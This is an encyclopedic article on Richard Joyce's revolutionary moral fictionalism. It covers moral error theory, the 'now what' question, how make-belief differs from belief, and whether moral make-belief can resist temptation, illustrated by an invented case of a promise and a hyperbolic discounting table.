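# Revolutionary moral fictionalism and whether it is stable under reflection

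## Moral error theory and the question of what to do with morality

Revolutionary moral fictionalism is a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are and whether any of them is true. It is the view that people who have concluded that nothing is morally right or wrong should keep thinking and talking in moral terms but stop believing what they say. The philosopher Richard Joyce proposed it in *The Myth of Morality* (2001) and reworked it in *Morality: From Error to Fiction* (2024). A recurring doubt is whether a person could do this for long, since someone who thinks hard about why she treats morality as a fiction may find that she can no longer do so.

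Revolutionary moral fictionalism is a response to moral error theory, which holds that moral judgements are beliefs that aim at truth and that all of them are untrue, because the moral properties they refer to do not exist. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, Joyce compares error theory with atheism. An atheist usually agrees with the believer that "God loves you" is a claim about how things are, but thinks there is no god to make it true. Similarly, the error theorist thinks that someone who says "stealing is wrong" is trying to state a fact about stealing, but that no such fact exists.

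### How a whole way of talking can be mistaken

Joyce uses the example of phlogiston to explain how competent speakers could use a word every day, agree about when to apply it, and still never say anything true with it. Chemists before Lavoisier thought phlogiston was a substance stored in combustible things and released when they burned. They could point to any flame and say that phlogiston was escaping, and they agreed about the cases. When the theory turned out to be false, Georg Stahl, one of its chief proponents, could not have replied that he had meant Lavoisier's oxygen all along and had merely got a detail wrong, because being released in burning was part of what made something phlogiston.

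Joyce calls a commitment of this kind non-negotiable and suggests a rough test for it. The test involves a foreign people who have a word resembling ours but deny one of the things we say about its subject. If that denial is enough to make us refuse to translate their word as ours, the thing they deny is non-negotiable.

An argument for an error theory has two steps. The conceptual step identifies a non-negotiable commitment of the way of talking in question, and the substantive step shows that this commitment is false. J. L. Mackie, who gave error theory its name, argued this way about morality in 1977. He held that moral talk commits people to requirements that exist in the nature of things without anyone imposing them, and that there are no such requirements.

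### Joyce's argument from reasons

Joyce keeps Mackie's two steps but states the commitment more exactly, in terms of reasons for action. Imagine that Nora has promised to help a neighbour move house on Saturday, and by Friday she no longer wants to. She may still have reasons to go, perhaps because she is fond of him, will need his help in the spring, or would hate to be known as unreliable. These are hypothetical reasons, which depend on what the agent wants. But if she didn't care for the neighbour, would never need him, and could break her word without anyone finding out, most people would say that she still ought to go, and would not accept "but I don't want to" as an answer. They would be attributing to her a categorical reason, one that holds whatever she wants.

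The argument then runs as follows.

1. If a person has a moral obligation to do something, she has a categorical reason to do it.
2. There are no categorical reasons; every reason to act depends on the agent's desires and interests.
3. So nobody has any moral obligations.

The first premise, that anyone making a moral statement claims to give categorical reasons, is conceptual. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Myth of Morality* (2001), Joyce holds that we would not recognise a statement as moral without this claim. The second premise, that no such reasons exist, is substantive, and Joyce spends three chapters on it. Some philosophers reject the first premise, agreeing that categorical reasons would be bizarre but denying that morality needs them. Others reject the second, holding that morality does need categorical reasons and that they exist.

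Joyce also considers an argument for error theory based on motivation, and finds it weak. The argument is that moral talk commits people to a false thesis, namely that anyone who sincerely judges an act obligatory must have at least some motivation to do it. Joyce doubts that moral talk carries this commitment, but he agrees that the thesis is false. He cites literary villains such as Aaron in *Titus Andronicus*, who seem to understand perfectly well what is wrong and to pursue it for that very reason. So on Joyce's view, nothing in the nature of moral judgement guarantees that it will move even a sincere believer. If moral thoughts usually do move people, that is a fact about human psychology, and whether they would still do so after people stopped believing them is also a psychological question.

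Moral error theory implies less than one might fear. Joyce's *Moral Fictionalism*, a 2011 article for general readers, argues that the error theorist can still say that someone should not have another glass of wine, or that she has legal obligations, since neither claim is a moral one. He thinks that punching babies has no moral status, not even that of being permissible, but he may still detest it and want it stopped. In Nora's case, he claims only that if every reason based on her wants is gone, she has no other reason.

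### What should an error theorist do next?

Philosophers call the question of what to do with morality if error theory is true the "now what" question. Jaquet (2020), in *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem*, explains why someone who thinks there is nothing we morally ought to do can still coherently ask it. The "ought" in the question is hypothetical, meaning that it concerns what would serve the ends that error theorists actually have. A philosopher who denies that there are even hypothetical reasons cannot ask it.

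Discovering that moral beliefs are mistaken does not settle what to do with them. People who become atheists normally stop believing that God disapproves of things. But some philosophers hold that arithmetic is also mistaken, because it presupposes numbers that do not exist, and Jaquet points out that it would be disastrous to stop believing that one and one make two for that reason. Moral beliefs could resemble either case.

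Joyce approaches the question of what to do with morality by weighing advantages and disadvantages, measured by how far people's preferences are satisfied. He asks it on behalf of a group who share many interests and projects and who have all come to see morality as a bankrupt theory. Morris (2025), in *Morality*, a review of Joyce's 2024 book, also treats the question as strictly pragmatic, with an empirical answer. So nobody can argue for keeping morality on the ground that abandoning it would be wrong, because that is a moral reason and the group has already rejected such reasons. The assessment must also be of a lasting habit of mind rather than a choice made on each occasion, because people cannot adopt and drop beliefs at will.

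The literature offers five main answers, and Nora's promise shows how they differ.

Abolitionists, such as Richard Garner, advise error theorists to give up moral thought and talk because they think it does more harm than good. Nora would drop the idea that she owes the neighbour anything and consider her other reasons for going. Conservationists, such as Jonas Olson, advise keeping genuine moral beliefs in daily life and recalling error theory only in critical contexts, where a person weighs sceptical arguments and says what she really believes, as in a philosophy seminar. Nora would still believe on Saturday morning that she must keep her word, and would deny it in the seminar on Monday.

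Revolutionary fictionalists want the error theorist to replace her moral beliefs with make-belief. She would go along with moral claims in thought and action but still deny them if someone asked in earnest.

The other two answers revise what moral judgements consist of. Toby Svoboda defends revisionary expressivism, under which Nora would replace her belief that promise-breaking is wrong with disapproval of it. Matt Lutz and others defend revisionary naturalism, under which she would replace that belief with one about ordinary facts, for instance that breaking the promise would cause distress or that she disapproves of it.

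Jaquet doubts that these last two options differ from abolitionism. Abolitionists already allow people to disapprove of things and to notice distress, and Garner recommends replacing morality with other motivational aids. Since nothing about the substitutes is distinctively moral, Jaquet concludes that expressivists and naturalists are really abolitionists, and that only a version of fictionalism in which speakers utter moral sentences without asserting them revises morality rather than discarding it. Wouter Kalf, himself a naturalist, has since addressed this charge in *Which answers to the now what question collapse into abolitionism (if any)?* (2023).

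Joyce's case for fictionalism starts from what he calls a pickle. He objects to conservationism because a person who accepts error theory and keeps her moral beliefs contradicts herself, and he thinks that habitually believing things against good evidence is harmful in the long run. But moral thinking is also useful, chiefly, he argues, as a support for self-control, and abolitionists lose that benefit. Make-belief is supposed to keep some of the benefit without the contradiction. In the 2011 article, however, Joyce says that he can easily imagine people getting on well without moral judgements, and in some respects better than we do. Nor does he promise that make-belief brings all the advantages of sincere belief. It is worth adopting if it brings some of them with no added disadvantages, and it may be good advice for only some people.

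Expressivists and naturalists apply stricter standards. Jaquet reports that they want a solution to avoid moral error, give people reasons and motives to act, leave room for real disagreement, and allow moral reasoning. They grant that fictionalism avoids error but complain that it does badly on the rest. For example, moral reasoning is a problem because a person can make a fiction out of contradictory claims. The complaint about motives bears most directly on whether a single person could live by the fiction.

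### Describing morality and reforming it

The word "revolutionary" distinguishes Joyce's view from hermeneutic moral fictionalism, the claim that ordinary moral talk is already a kind of fiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism* (2007), hermeneutic fictionalists describe how people now use a way of talking, whereas revolutionary fictionalists say how people ought to use it.

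Mark Kalderon defends the hermeneutic view of morality. He holds that "it is right to help those in distress" has a content that could be true or false, but that people who say it are not expressing a belief in that content. If he is right, ordinary speakers make no mistake, because they are not aiming at the truth. Joyce thinks they are, and part of his evidence in the 2001 book is how speakers respond when pressed. A storyteller who is asked whether she really believes in Sherlock Holmes will say no, whereas someone who has just condemned a theft will normally say yes when asked whether she really believes it was wrong.

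The difference between Kalderon's fictionalism and Joyce's matters for stability. On Kalderon's account, people's attitude to morality has never been one of belief, and they have evidently managed. Joyce asks them to adopt a new attitude deliberately, for a purpose, after learning that the old one rested on a mistake. A revolutionary fictionalist can therefore remember what she gave up and why, and can ask whether the purpose is a good one.

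Crispin Wright raised a further problem for error theorists in general. If they can sort moral claims into acceptable and unacceptable ones by some standard other than truth, such as whether the claims help people to cooperate, why not say that moral truth consists in meeting this standard? The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objectivity* (2011) applies this objection to Joyce, arguing that if pretending works, the pretence threatens to become ordinary moral truth and fictionalism undercuts itself. Joyce's phlogiston example suggests a reply. Stahl could not rescue his theory by relabelling oxygen as phlogiston, and if categorical reasons are as central to morality as storage and release were to phlogiston, then useful claims without them are not moral truths. Wright allows that a reply along these lines might work, though he knew of no promising argument for it. The reply also leaves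 the fictionalist relying heavily on the first premise of the argument for error theory.

### Three ways to be unstable

An attitude is stable under reflection if the agent still holds it, and it can still guide her actions, after she has considered what it is, why she has it and what it does. These are three separate tests for moral make-belief, which could pass one and fail another.

It is disputed whether make-belief can still motivate people. Suppose that on Friday evening Nora is offered a pleasanter way to spend Saturday. A sincere believer in her position would think that she must go, and would take that thought to be true. Nora has the same thought, but if anyone asked her seriously, she would be disposed to say that it is not true. Morris finds it hard to see why such a thought should have much power over her just when she has a strong reason to act against it. Joyce replies, in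 outline, that a fiction can grip people while they are not attending to its falsity, as a film does. Since he does not think that moral judgement motivates by its nature, the dispute is largely about human psychology.

Even if the fiction moved Nora strongly, she might have difficulty endorsing her attitude toward it once she examined its purpose. Within the fiction she must keep her promise whatever she wants, but her only reason for having the fiction is that it serves what she wants. In the terms of Joyce's later work, the fiction's content is Kantian and its justification is Humean. Morris suspects an inconsistency, since Joyce wants the rules to have a "no-questions-asked finality" but also counts it an advantage of fictionalism that people can adjust the rules when they stop being useful. If Nora knows that her promise-keeping rule is open to review on grounds of usefulness, she may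 decide on Friday evening to review it rather than follow it.

Becoming a fictionalist may change which moral rules a person follows. Before she accepted error theory, Nora may have believed that she owed help to people who would never be able to help her. She kept that rule because she thought it true. As a fictionalist she can keep it only because it is useful, and Joyce accepts that usefulness is the test of what goes into the fiction. The rules she learned as a child are very unlikely to be exactly those that serve her preferences best. So even if she is still moved by the fiction and comfortable with its purpose, she could find that some of her old obligations have dropped out of it. That would spoil one of the attractions of Joyce's proposal, which he offers partly to calm the fear that accepting error theory would overturn ordinary life.

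## How make-belief differs from belief

It can be hard to tell a moral fictionalist from a sincere moral believer, since both may say that breaking promises is wrong, reproach people who do it, and feel guilty after doing it themselves. Joyce therefore distinguishes belief from make-belief by what a person would say when she examines the matter as critically as she ever does. In *The Myth of Morality*, he writes that what someone believes "cannot be simply read off her actions, speech and thought", and he gives doing philosophy as a familiar example of a context that settles what she believes (quoted on the philosophy blog Language Goes on Holiday, 2011).

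### Joyce's definitions

In *Moral Beliefs for the Error Theorist?*, Jaquet and Naar restate Joyce's account as follows, where S is a person and p is a claim.

- S believes that p only if two things hold: in her most critical contexts she has assented to p, and she remains disposed to assent to it there.
- S make-believes that p only if three things hold: there are some contexts in which she is disposed to assent to p; in her most critical contexts she has assented to not-p; and she remains disposed to assent to not-p there.
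- One context is more critical than another if and only if it involves scrutiny and questioning of the kind of attitudes that people hold in the other, but not vice versa.

Jaquet explains in his later paper that assent here is a mental act, not a speech act, so a hypocrite who calls stealing wrong without thinking so does not assent to the claim. A disposition is a fact about what someone would do, so a person can have one even when nothing triggers it, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it.

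Under the third clause, one context is more critical than another if it calls the other into question. People who argue about abortion normally assume that there is a correct answer. They question that assumption when they do metaethics, but they do not question their metaethical conclusions when they return to arguing about abortion. Metaethics is therefore the more critical context. On Jaquet and Naar's understanding, anyone who wonders whether there are moral truths at all is doing metaethics, even without a philosophy degree.

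Suppose Nora thinks on Saturday that she must keep her promise to help her neighbour, but in Monday's seminar she denies that anyone is ever morally required to do anything. Because the seminar is the more critical context, her Saturday thought is make-belief. A friend who has the same thought on Saturday, and who has defended it in the seminar and would do so again, believes it. The two already differ on Saturday, although they may say and do the same things that day.

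The words "only if" mean that these conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. In May 2014 Joyce told Jaquet and Naar that he had meant only to describe one crucial difference between the two attitudes, not to define them. Jaquet grants that the account may not capture what people ordinarily mean by make-belief, but he thinks his own argument needs only that the attitude he calls make-belief involves genuine moral judgements and that abolitionists cannot recommend it.

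### Believing in the story and playing a part in it

People can take two attitudes to a story, and fictionalists disagree about which to copy. Jaquet and Naar use the horror film *The Blair Witch Project* to explain the difference. A viewer describing the plot to a friend may say, "There is a witch in the woods." She believes, correctly, that in the film there is a witch in the woods. When the actress Heather Donahue says the same words in character, she is going along with the claim that there is a witch, from inside the story, rather than reporting what happens in the film.

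Content fictionalists want error theorists to take the viewer's attitude to morality. Nora would replace her belief that promise-breaking is wrong with the belief that promise-breaking is wrong according to the moral fiction. Force fictionalists, such as Joyce, want error theorists to take the actress's attitude. Nora would then make-believe that promise-breaking is wrong, changing her attitude to the thought without changing its content.

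In *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide*, an article about treating talk of beliefs and desires as a fiction, Joyce observes that someone telling Perrault's story of Cinderella says that a pumpkin turned into a coach, not that it did so according to Perrault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his objection that content fictionalists confuse telling a story with describing one.

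Content fictionalists also have to say what is true in their fiction, and stories have gaps. Joyce, for example, has no view on whether Cinderella has forty-six chromosomes in the tale. That gap doesn't matter in a fairy tale, but a moral fiction might well have gaps in cases that people need to decide.

Content fictionalism would, however, make the problem of stability much easier. The belief that promise-breaking is wrong according to the moral fiction is true, so Nora could repeat it in the seminar without embarrassment, and reflecting on error theory would give her no reason to drop it. But for the same reason it is doubtful that she would still be making moral judgements. Jaquet argues that being wrong according to a fiction is as natural a property as causing distress, so content fictionalists, like naturalists, have replaced morality with something else and are therefore abolitionists.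 Force fictionalists keep the claim that promise-breaking is wrong, which Nora denies on Monday, so they have to explain how she can still assent to it on Saturdays.

### Trying the definition on cases

Donahue fits Joyce's conditions. She takes the witch's existence for granted while she plays her part, and denies it when she discusses the film afterwards. Acting is the less critical context because, while acting, she does not question the assumptions she makes when discussing the film. An absorbed filmgoer also fits. He may not think once in two hours that the witch is unreal, but he would say so if someone stopped the film and asked.

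Joyce gives the example of Mary Lincoln, who was watching a play with her husband when John Wilkes Booth shot him. Her engagement with the play surely ended at that moment. Joyce takes this to be typical of make-belief, which people abandon in favour of belief "when push comes to shove". But an emergency drove the play from Mrs Lincoln's mind, not sceptical arguments against it. Moral make-belief must survive emergencies to be of any use, because they are among the occasions when people most need their moral rules. The fictionalist wants an attitude that people give up under philosophical scrutiny and for very little else, and the theatre offers no example of one.

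A filmgoer who acts on what she has seen is a harder case. Joyce suggests that *The Blair Witch Project* might lead someone to cancel a camping trip. Olson, the conservationist, replies that a genuine belief must be responsible, perhaps that there may be a killer in the woods. Jaquet and Naar answer that nearly everyone believed that much before seeing the film, and that people go camping anyway, so the viewer who cancels must be thinking that there is probably a killer in the woods. She would reject this thought if she examined it calmly, so by Joyce's conditions she make-believes it. Many people would say that she believed it for an evening. Jaquet and Naar can call it make-belief only because they accept Joyce's test, which Olson disputes.

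The conditions also cover thoughts that have nothing to do with fiction. One of Joyce's examples is a person who tells herself that she ought to do exactly fifty sit-ups a day. If she stopped to think, she would agree only that she ought to do about fifty on most days, so she believes this and make-believes the stricter rule. Joyce means the category to be this wide, and it helps his proposal, since few people could consciously pretend all the time. But it also lets someone satisfy the definition without doing anything that feels like pretending.

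Jaquet and Naar imagine Bob, who argues himself into error theory in an undergraduate thesis, then becomes an accountant and spends twenty years without thinking about philosophy or being seriously asked whether anything is wrong. They do not know whether he is still an error theorist, because that depends on whether he is still disposed to deny that anything is wrong, which is an empirical matter.

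Someone who has never considered the question fits the definition badly. Suppose she makes moral claims all her life but would accept error theory if a philosopher explained it to her. She does not believe her moral claims, because she would deny them in her most critical contexts. But she does not make-believe them either, because she has never denied them. Joyce is less strict in the later article, where he says that a disposition to deny a claim when asked seriously "may suffice" to show that a speaker does not wholeheartedly believe it, and that we might then say she is treating it as make-belief. If so, many people who have never heard of error theory could already be making believe. That seems uncomfortably close to hermeneutic fictionalism, the view that ordinary moral talk is already a kind of fiction.

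### Making believe without noticing

Joyce accepts that people can make-believe without being aware of it. His main argument is that make-belief consists partly in a disposition, and a disposition need not feel like anything. A speaker may call things right and wrong all day without thinking of fiction, and still be disposed to deny those claims under serious questioning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kendall Walton, whose theory of make-believe many fictionalists use, similarly holds that a speaker can take part in a pretence without actively pretending.

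A revolutionary fictionalist recommends a change from one attitude to another, so people must be discernibly different after the change. Joyce points out that if they were not, and fictionalists merely chose to interpret reformed speakers charitably, as making believe, nothing would stop fictionalists from interpreting unreformed speakers the same way. Nobody would have been in error to begin with, and revolutionary fictionalism would collapse into hermeneutic fictionalism. He concludes that reformed speakers must be able to become aware that they are making believe, though they need not be aware of it all the time.

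This condition is weak enough to leave ordinary life undisturbed, as Joyce wants. Language Goes on Holiday finds fictionalism "a little irrelevant" because a fictionalist would ignore it nearly all the time. The complaint is fair if fictionalism is supposed to change how Nora talks to her neighbour, but less so if the aim is to let her go on talking as she did without holding beliefs she has good reason to reject. Joyce later made this inattention part of the method, modelling the attitude on the suspension of disbelief in *Yes to moral fictionalism; no to religious fictionalism* (2024).

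Joyce's second argument for unnoticed make-belief is that what a speaker does with her words depends partly on the conventions around her. In a community where "once upon a time" opens a story, a newcomer who uses the phrase without knowing this may start telling one, whatever he intended. Conversely, if a woman in our community pointed at flames and said that phlogiston was escaping, we would take her to be making a false assertion. Joyce is not sure that the woman could turn it into pretence merely by privately intending to pretend.

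Joyce's view of conventions is awkward for the error theorist Kalf has in mind, who must decide what to do on her own in a society of people who believe that some moral judgements are true. If Joyce is right, she may end up asserting that stealing is wrong every time she says so, even though in thought she only make-believes it. Kalf thinks the now-what question has much practical relevance only for someone in her position, since a whole society of error theorists is unlikely ever to exist. Joyce originally asked the question on behalf of a group, which could set up its own convention.

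### Is it simply belief under another name?

Olson rejects Joyce's test for which attitudes count as beliefs. He thinks a person can believe something in everyday life that she disbelieves when she reflects. Someone at a rally may really believe a charismatic politician whom she knows, on cooler reflection, to be a liar. People who accept Pascal's wager advise us to believe in God in daily life even if we ought to deny his existence when doing philosophy. Some utilitarians advise people to believe in ordinary situations that killing is always wrong, and to disbelieve it when they do moral theory. Such advice may be mistaken, but it does not seem confused. It would be confused on Joyce's account, because people cannot believe a claim that they are disposed to reject in their most critical contexts.

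Machuca, in *Moral Skepticism, Fictionalism, and Insulation*, distinguishes three ways in which everyday moral beliefs might be insulated from moral scepticism. They are logically insulated if the truth of scepticism implies nothing about whether they are true. They are epistemically insulated if accepting scepticism does not mean that one should give them up. They are psychologically insulated if people can keep them, or cannot help keeping them, despite accepting scepticism. Olson's advice requires at least psychological insulation. Joyce's definition rules it out, because if Nora denies every moral claim in the seminar, nothing she thinks on Saturday counts as a moral belief.

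Joyce and Olson describe Nora's Saturday differently, but they may not disagree about what she should do. Jaquet and Naar note that on both views the error theorist should deny moral claims in her most critical contexts and assent to some of them elsewhere. The only difference is that Olson calls the everyday attitude a belief. Jaquet and Naar argue that unless conservationists can say more about this difference, they are in effect recommending fictionalism.

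One form of conservationism does differ from Joyce's view. In this form, an error theorist might assent to moral claims even in some of her most critical contexts, and to error theory in others. Jaquet and Naar think this is coherent but too implausible to attract even conservationists, though they admit they have no decisive argument against it. They also doubt that Olson means this.

Jaquet and Naar then consider how a conservationist might separate belief from make-belief without relying on Joyce's test. She might say that beliefs motivate and make-beliefs do not. But Joyce recommends make-belief because he thinks it can motivate, so she would be attacking an attitude he does not recommend. Alternatively, she might say that beliefs are serious, and that make-belief is unserious because it involves a disposition to remind oneself now and then that the claim is false. Jaquet and Naar answer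 that the fictionalist's moral attitudes need not involve this disposition, and typically would not. They add that ordinary make-belief does not require it either, since people lost in a novel do not keep reminding themselves that the characters are unreal.

Jaquet and Naar's reply about seriousness is in some tension with another part of their case. Olson fears that make-believers will slip into real moral belief if they never remind themselves that morality is a fiction. Jaquet and Naar reply that a committed error theorist, unlike Bob, cares about how to live with her theory and will think about metaethics often enough to keep believing it. The two replies are compatible if her reflections are a separate activity, prompted by intellectual interest, and not part of her moral attitude. But then Nora's thinking in the seminar has to stay fairly separate from her moral attitude on Saturday,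 and it is hard to see what in Joyce's definition would keep them separate.

The argument that the two views coincide also weakens the case for fictionalism. If fictionalists and conservationists live the same way, Joyce's complaint that conservationists contradict themselves is only about what to call a state of mind, and fictionalists cannot claim to have avoided any real harm. Jaquet and Naar concede part of this. In Joyce's example, a man chased by two lions wrongly believes that both have given up, stops running and dies. Jaquet and Naar observe that he would also have stopped if he had only make-believed it, because his actions depend on what he assents to while the lion is behind him, whatever he would say in a more critical context. They agree with Olson that Joyce has not shown that false make-belief is any safer than false belief.

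A better theory of belief may not help either side. In 2013 Jussi Suikkanen argued that fictionalists and conservationists both rely on conceptions of belief that conflict with the most appealing theories of belief. Jaquet and Naar think he is ultimately right. They therefore argue only that Olson's objections to Joyce fail if we grant Joyce's account of belief and make-belief.

### Why Jaquet thinks make-belief is still moral judgement

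In his later paper, Jaquet defends force fictionalism against the opposite charge, that it discards morality. He had denied that the expressivists' and naturalists' substitutes for moral belief are moral judgements, and they can reply that make-beliefs are not moral judgements either, since judgements are beliefs.

Jaquet gives two answers. The first is that make-beliefs still dispose people to accept genuine moral claims. When Nora thinks on Saturday that breaking her promise would be wrong, she attributes to that act a property that error theorists say nothing has. Abolitionists want people to stop doing this, so they cannot accept the fictionalist's advice.

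Jaquet's other answer depends on what a judgement is. Many writers on metaethics treat judgements as beliefs, which are lasting states. Philosophers of mind, Jaquet says, usually treat them as the mental acts that beliefs dispose us to perform. If he is right, Nora and her sincere friend perform the same act on Saturday when each accepts that she must go, and their acts differ only on Monday. Both women make moral judgements, though only the friend has a moral belief. So Jaquet counts force fictionalism as the only truly revisionary answer to the now-what question. Kalf, who disputes the rest of his argument, agrees that fictionalism does not collapse into abolitionism.

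This is a good defence against abolitionists, but it brings fictionalism closer to conservationism. If the believer and the make-believer judge in the same way in everyday life, a conservationist would not want to change anything in the act of judging itself. Jaquet acknowledges in a note that if conservationism reduces to force fictionalism, as he and Naar suggested, there may be only two answers to the now-what question. The defence also makes it less clear that make-belief avoids moral error. Nora no longer has a false moral belief, but on Jaquet's account she still makes a moral judgement whenever she thinks that she must keep her word, and error theorists hold that no such judgement is true.

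### What the distinction has to deliver

Joyce's definition of moral make-belief includes denial in critical contexts, so Nora can deny her moral claims on reflection and still make-believe them. A moral belief in Joyce's sense could not survive her accepting error theory. But the definition does not ensure that Nora will go on make-believing. The stability of her attitude depends on whether her pattern of denying moral claims in one context and assenting to them in another lasts or breaks down over time.

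Make-belief could break down because the fictionalist's denial of moral claims fades, as may have happened to Bob, or because her moral feelings weaken it. Jaquet and Naar imagine Maria, an error theorist whom guilt, pity and indignation overwhelm so often that she begins to express doubts about error theory. If she doubts it only while the feeling lasts, she can return to her old view once she calms down and thinks critically. If she still doubts it then, she is treating her emotions as evidence that error theory is false, and she may become a moral believer again. Jaquet and Naar see no objection to fictionalism in this, because error theorists should be open to changing their minds and nobody sensible would advise them to avoid whatever might persuade them. They are right that Maria has done nothing unreasonable. But if her doubts persist, the habit of making believe has ended her make-belief.

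The pattern could also break down if the denial spread into the rest of Nora's life and she stopped assenting to moral claims at all. This could happen whether we call her everyday attitude make-belief, as Joyce does, or belief, as Olson does. The choice affects whether she contradicts herself, but either way she must be able to think on Saturday that she has to go, having earlier denied that anyone ever has to do anything.

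Nora also cannot rely on the seminar to keep the two thoughts apart. According to Jaquet and Naar, a person is in a critical context whenever she reminds herself of her theory, even if she is not doing serious metaethics at the time. Nora could therefore enter one at home on Friday evening, while considering the more pleasant invitation, by remembering that she does not believe in obligations.

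## Whether a known fiction can hold out against temptation

Nora's Friday evening matters to revolutionary fictionalism because Joyce recommends moral make-belief mainly as a help against temptation. His critics object that Nora will remember that morality is a fiction just when she needs it to restrain her.

### Joyce's argument from weakness of will

Joyce gave the argument in *The Myth of Morality* and again in a 2005 paper called "Moral Fictionalism". In outline it runs as follows.

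1. People often give in to a temptation that is close at hand, although by their own standards they would do better to resist it.
2. A person who thinks that she simply must do something is less likely to give in.
3. Make-believing that she must do it keeps some of this force.
4. Some protection against temptation is better than none.
5. So people who can no longer believe in moral requirements do better to make-believe in them than to give up moral thinking.

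The first premise describes weakness of will, or acting against one's own judgement of what would be best. An error theorist can regard this as a failing without appealing to moral facts, because it frustrates ends the agent really has.

For the second premise, Joyce relies on what he calls the "must-be-doneness" that people attach to an act when they think morality requires it. In his 2011 article, he suggests that this should help because moral thinking is quick, leaves less room for the excuses people use to sabotage their own plans, and can shut out calculation when calculating is itself the danger. For example, once Nora starts weighing a day at the beach against a day of carrying boxes, she is already more likely to choose the beach.

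Most of the controversy concerns the third premise. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Joyce's suggestion that make-belief might "function to bolster self-control against practical irrationality", so that people could get the practical benefits of moral belief without actually believing. This is a conjecture about human psychology, and Joyce's definition of make-belief doesn't support it, because the definition covers only what Nora would deny in the seminar, not how strongly her Saturday thoughts will move her.

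The fourth premise doesn't require Joyce to show that make-belief works as well as belief, because the error theorist has already lost belief. Abolitionists doubt that make-belief would meet his condition of adding no drawbacks, since it might bring morality's drawbacks along with its benefits. Jaquet and Naar report the abolitionists' complaints that morality protects inequality, burdens people with guilt and resentment, and makes conflicts harder to settle because each side is convinced it is right.

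Joyce's proposal is a kind of precommitment, an arrangement a person makes in advance to stop herself from giving in later. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast before his ship came within earshot of the Sirens. Similarly, the error theorist takes up moral make-belief while she is calm, as a standing habit, so that she won't have to decide at each temptation whether to use it. But the rope would have held Ulysses even if he changed his mind about it, whereas the error theorist is held back only by a thought that she can reconsider.

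### Fifty sit-ups

Joyce's sit-ups example shows how a thought might restrain someone who doesn't believe it. A person believes only that he should do about fifty sit-ups on most days, but he make-believes that he must do exactly fifty every day. The stricter rule is the better one to have in mind because the accurate one allows exceptions. With the accurate rule, he would have to decide every evening whether to exercise, and when he was tired he could always find a reason to make that day an exception.

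Jaquet and Naar argue that the make-belief must be what motivates him. He is motivated to do exactly fifty, but he believes only that he should do about fifty, so the belief cannot explain his motivation. They make the same point about another of Joyce's examples, a heavy drinker whose friend has died brutally because of alcohol. The drinker tells himself, "If I drink this will happen to me," though in a cooler moment he would put the chance at perhaps one in ten. The exaggerated thought is much more likely to keep him sober than the realistic estimate, and by Joyce's test it is make-belief. Olson denies that make-belief can motivate in this way, but he discusses only Joyce's example of the horror film that puts someone off camping, and Jaquet and Naar think he has missed the better cases.

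Their inference is not quite secure, however. The man doing sit-ups may also correctly believe that he will get fit only if he holds himself to an exact number. That belief would explain why he does fifty, with no appeal to make-believe, and Olson prefers this kind of explanation.

In both examples, the make-believe thought also exaggerates something the person really believes, and the moral case may differ in this respect. If the man on the sofa remembers that the number fifty is arbitrary, he still thinks he has good reason to exercise. If the drinker remembers the true odds, a one in ten chance of a brutal death is still a good reason to stay sober. "I must keep my word" can similarly be a strict version of Nora's belief that keeping her word usually serves her. But the moral thought also attributes to her a reason that does not depend on what she wants, and she thinks there are no such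 reasons, so correcting the thought removes more than an exaggeration.

### How much force must survive?

An invented example shows what the third and fourth premises require. Suppose that on a Wednesday Nora is looking ahead to Saturday of the following week, ten days away, when she has promised to help with the move. A day at the beach that Saturday would be worth 50 to her. If she keeps her promise, the neighbour will help her the following Thursday with a job of her own, and that is worth 100. If she lets him down, he won't come. Suppose also that she discounts future benefits by this rule:

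value now = amount ÷ (1 + 0.3 × days of delay)

The two options then change in value as the date approaches.

| Day | Beach (50 on day 10) | Neighbour's help (100 on day 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Wednesday) | 12.5 | 18.2 |
| 8 (Thursday) | 31.3 | 32.3 |
| 9 (Friday) | 38.5 | 35.7 |
| 10 (Saturday) | 50 | 40 |

From the first Wednesday until Thursday of the next week, Nora prefers to keep her promise. By Friday she prefers the beach, and by Saturday she prefers it by a margin of 10. The options have changed only in how near they are.

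Discounting alone does not cause the reversal. If Nora took off 10 per cent for each day of delay, the beach would be worth 17.4 and the neighbour's help 20.6 on day 0, and 50 and 59 on day 10. The help would always be worth about 1.18 times as much as the beach, because with a fixed percentage the ratio depends only on the five days between them. Under the first rule, a short extra wait matters much more when it is near than when it is far off, which is why psychologists use rules of this shape to describe temptation.

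Nora will keep her promise on Saturday only if the thought that she must go adds more than 10 to the value of going. Suppose a sincere moral belief would add 30. Make-belief then needs more than a third of the force of belief. With 40 per cent of that force, it adds 12 and Nora goes, but with 30 per cent it adds 9 and she spends the day at the beach, as she would have without it.

The fourth premise therefore needs care, since a little force may give no protection on a particular occasion, though it would give some over many occasions. Without any moral thought, Nora would hold out on Saturday against a day out worth less than 40 to her. With make-belief a third as strong as belief, she would hold out against one worth up to 50, and with sincere belief, one worth up to 70. So weak make-belief protects her against mild temptations, but not against stronger ones that a believer would resist.

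The example treats the moral thought as a weight on one side of a scale, but Joyce also describes it as something that stops the weighing. If it does, the thought either works or fails, and the important question is how often it works for someone who would deny it in the seminar. Even occasional success would benefit Nora, and the fourth premise would be true as it stands. But the thought's success would then depend on whether she stops to examine it.

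### Remembering at the wrong moment

The philosopher William Irwin gave the simplest form of the objection in a *New York Times* essay, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Moral, religious and free-will fictionalism* (2015). He expects fictionalists to remember that morality is a fiction whenever they don't want to do what it requires. If he is a fictionalist and wants to steal your pen, he writes, "the only thing that will stop me is prudence, not a fictional moral belief".

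Irwin's prediction is plausible because temptation gives people a motive to look for excuses. Jaquet and Naar describe a man called Frank, who sees some money he could steal and searches desperately for a reason to take it. He finds one in error theory, which implies that no act is really wrong. He concludes that stealing the money wouldn't be wrong, and he takes it.

Frank's reasoning is poor. Error theorists do not think that stealing is morally permissible either, so their theory gives him no licence. It removes one reason not to steal without giving him a reason to steal, and he keeps any other reasons not to, such as the risk of being caught and any sympathy he feels for the owner. But the make-believe prohibition was meant to stop him from weighing those other reasons against the money, and when he is tempted, even a bad argument is enough to start him weighing them.

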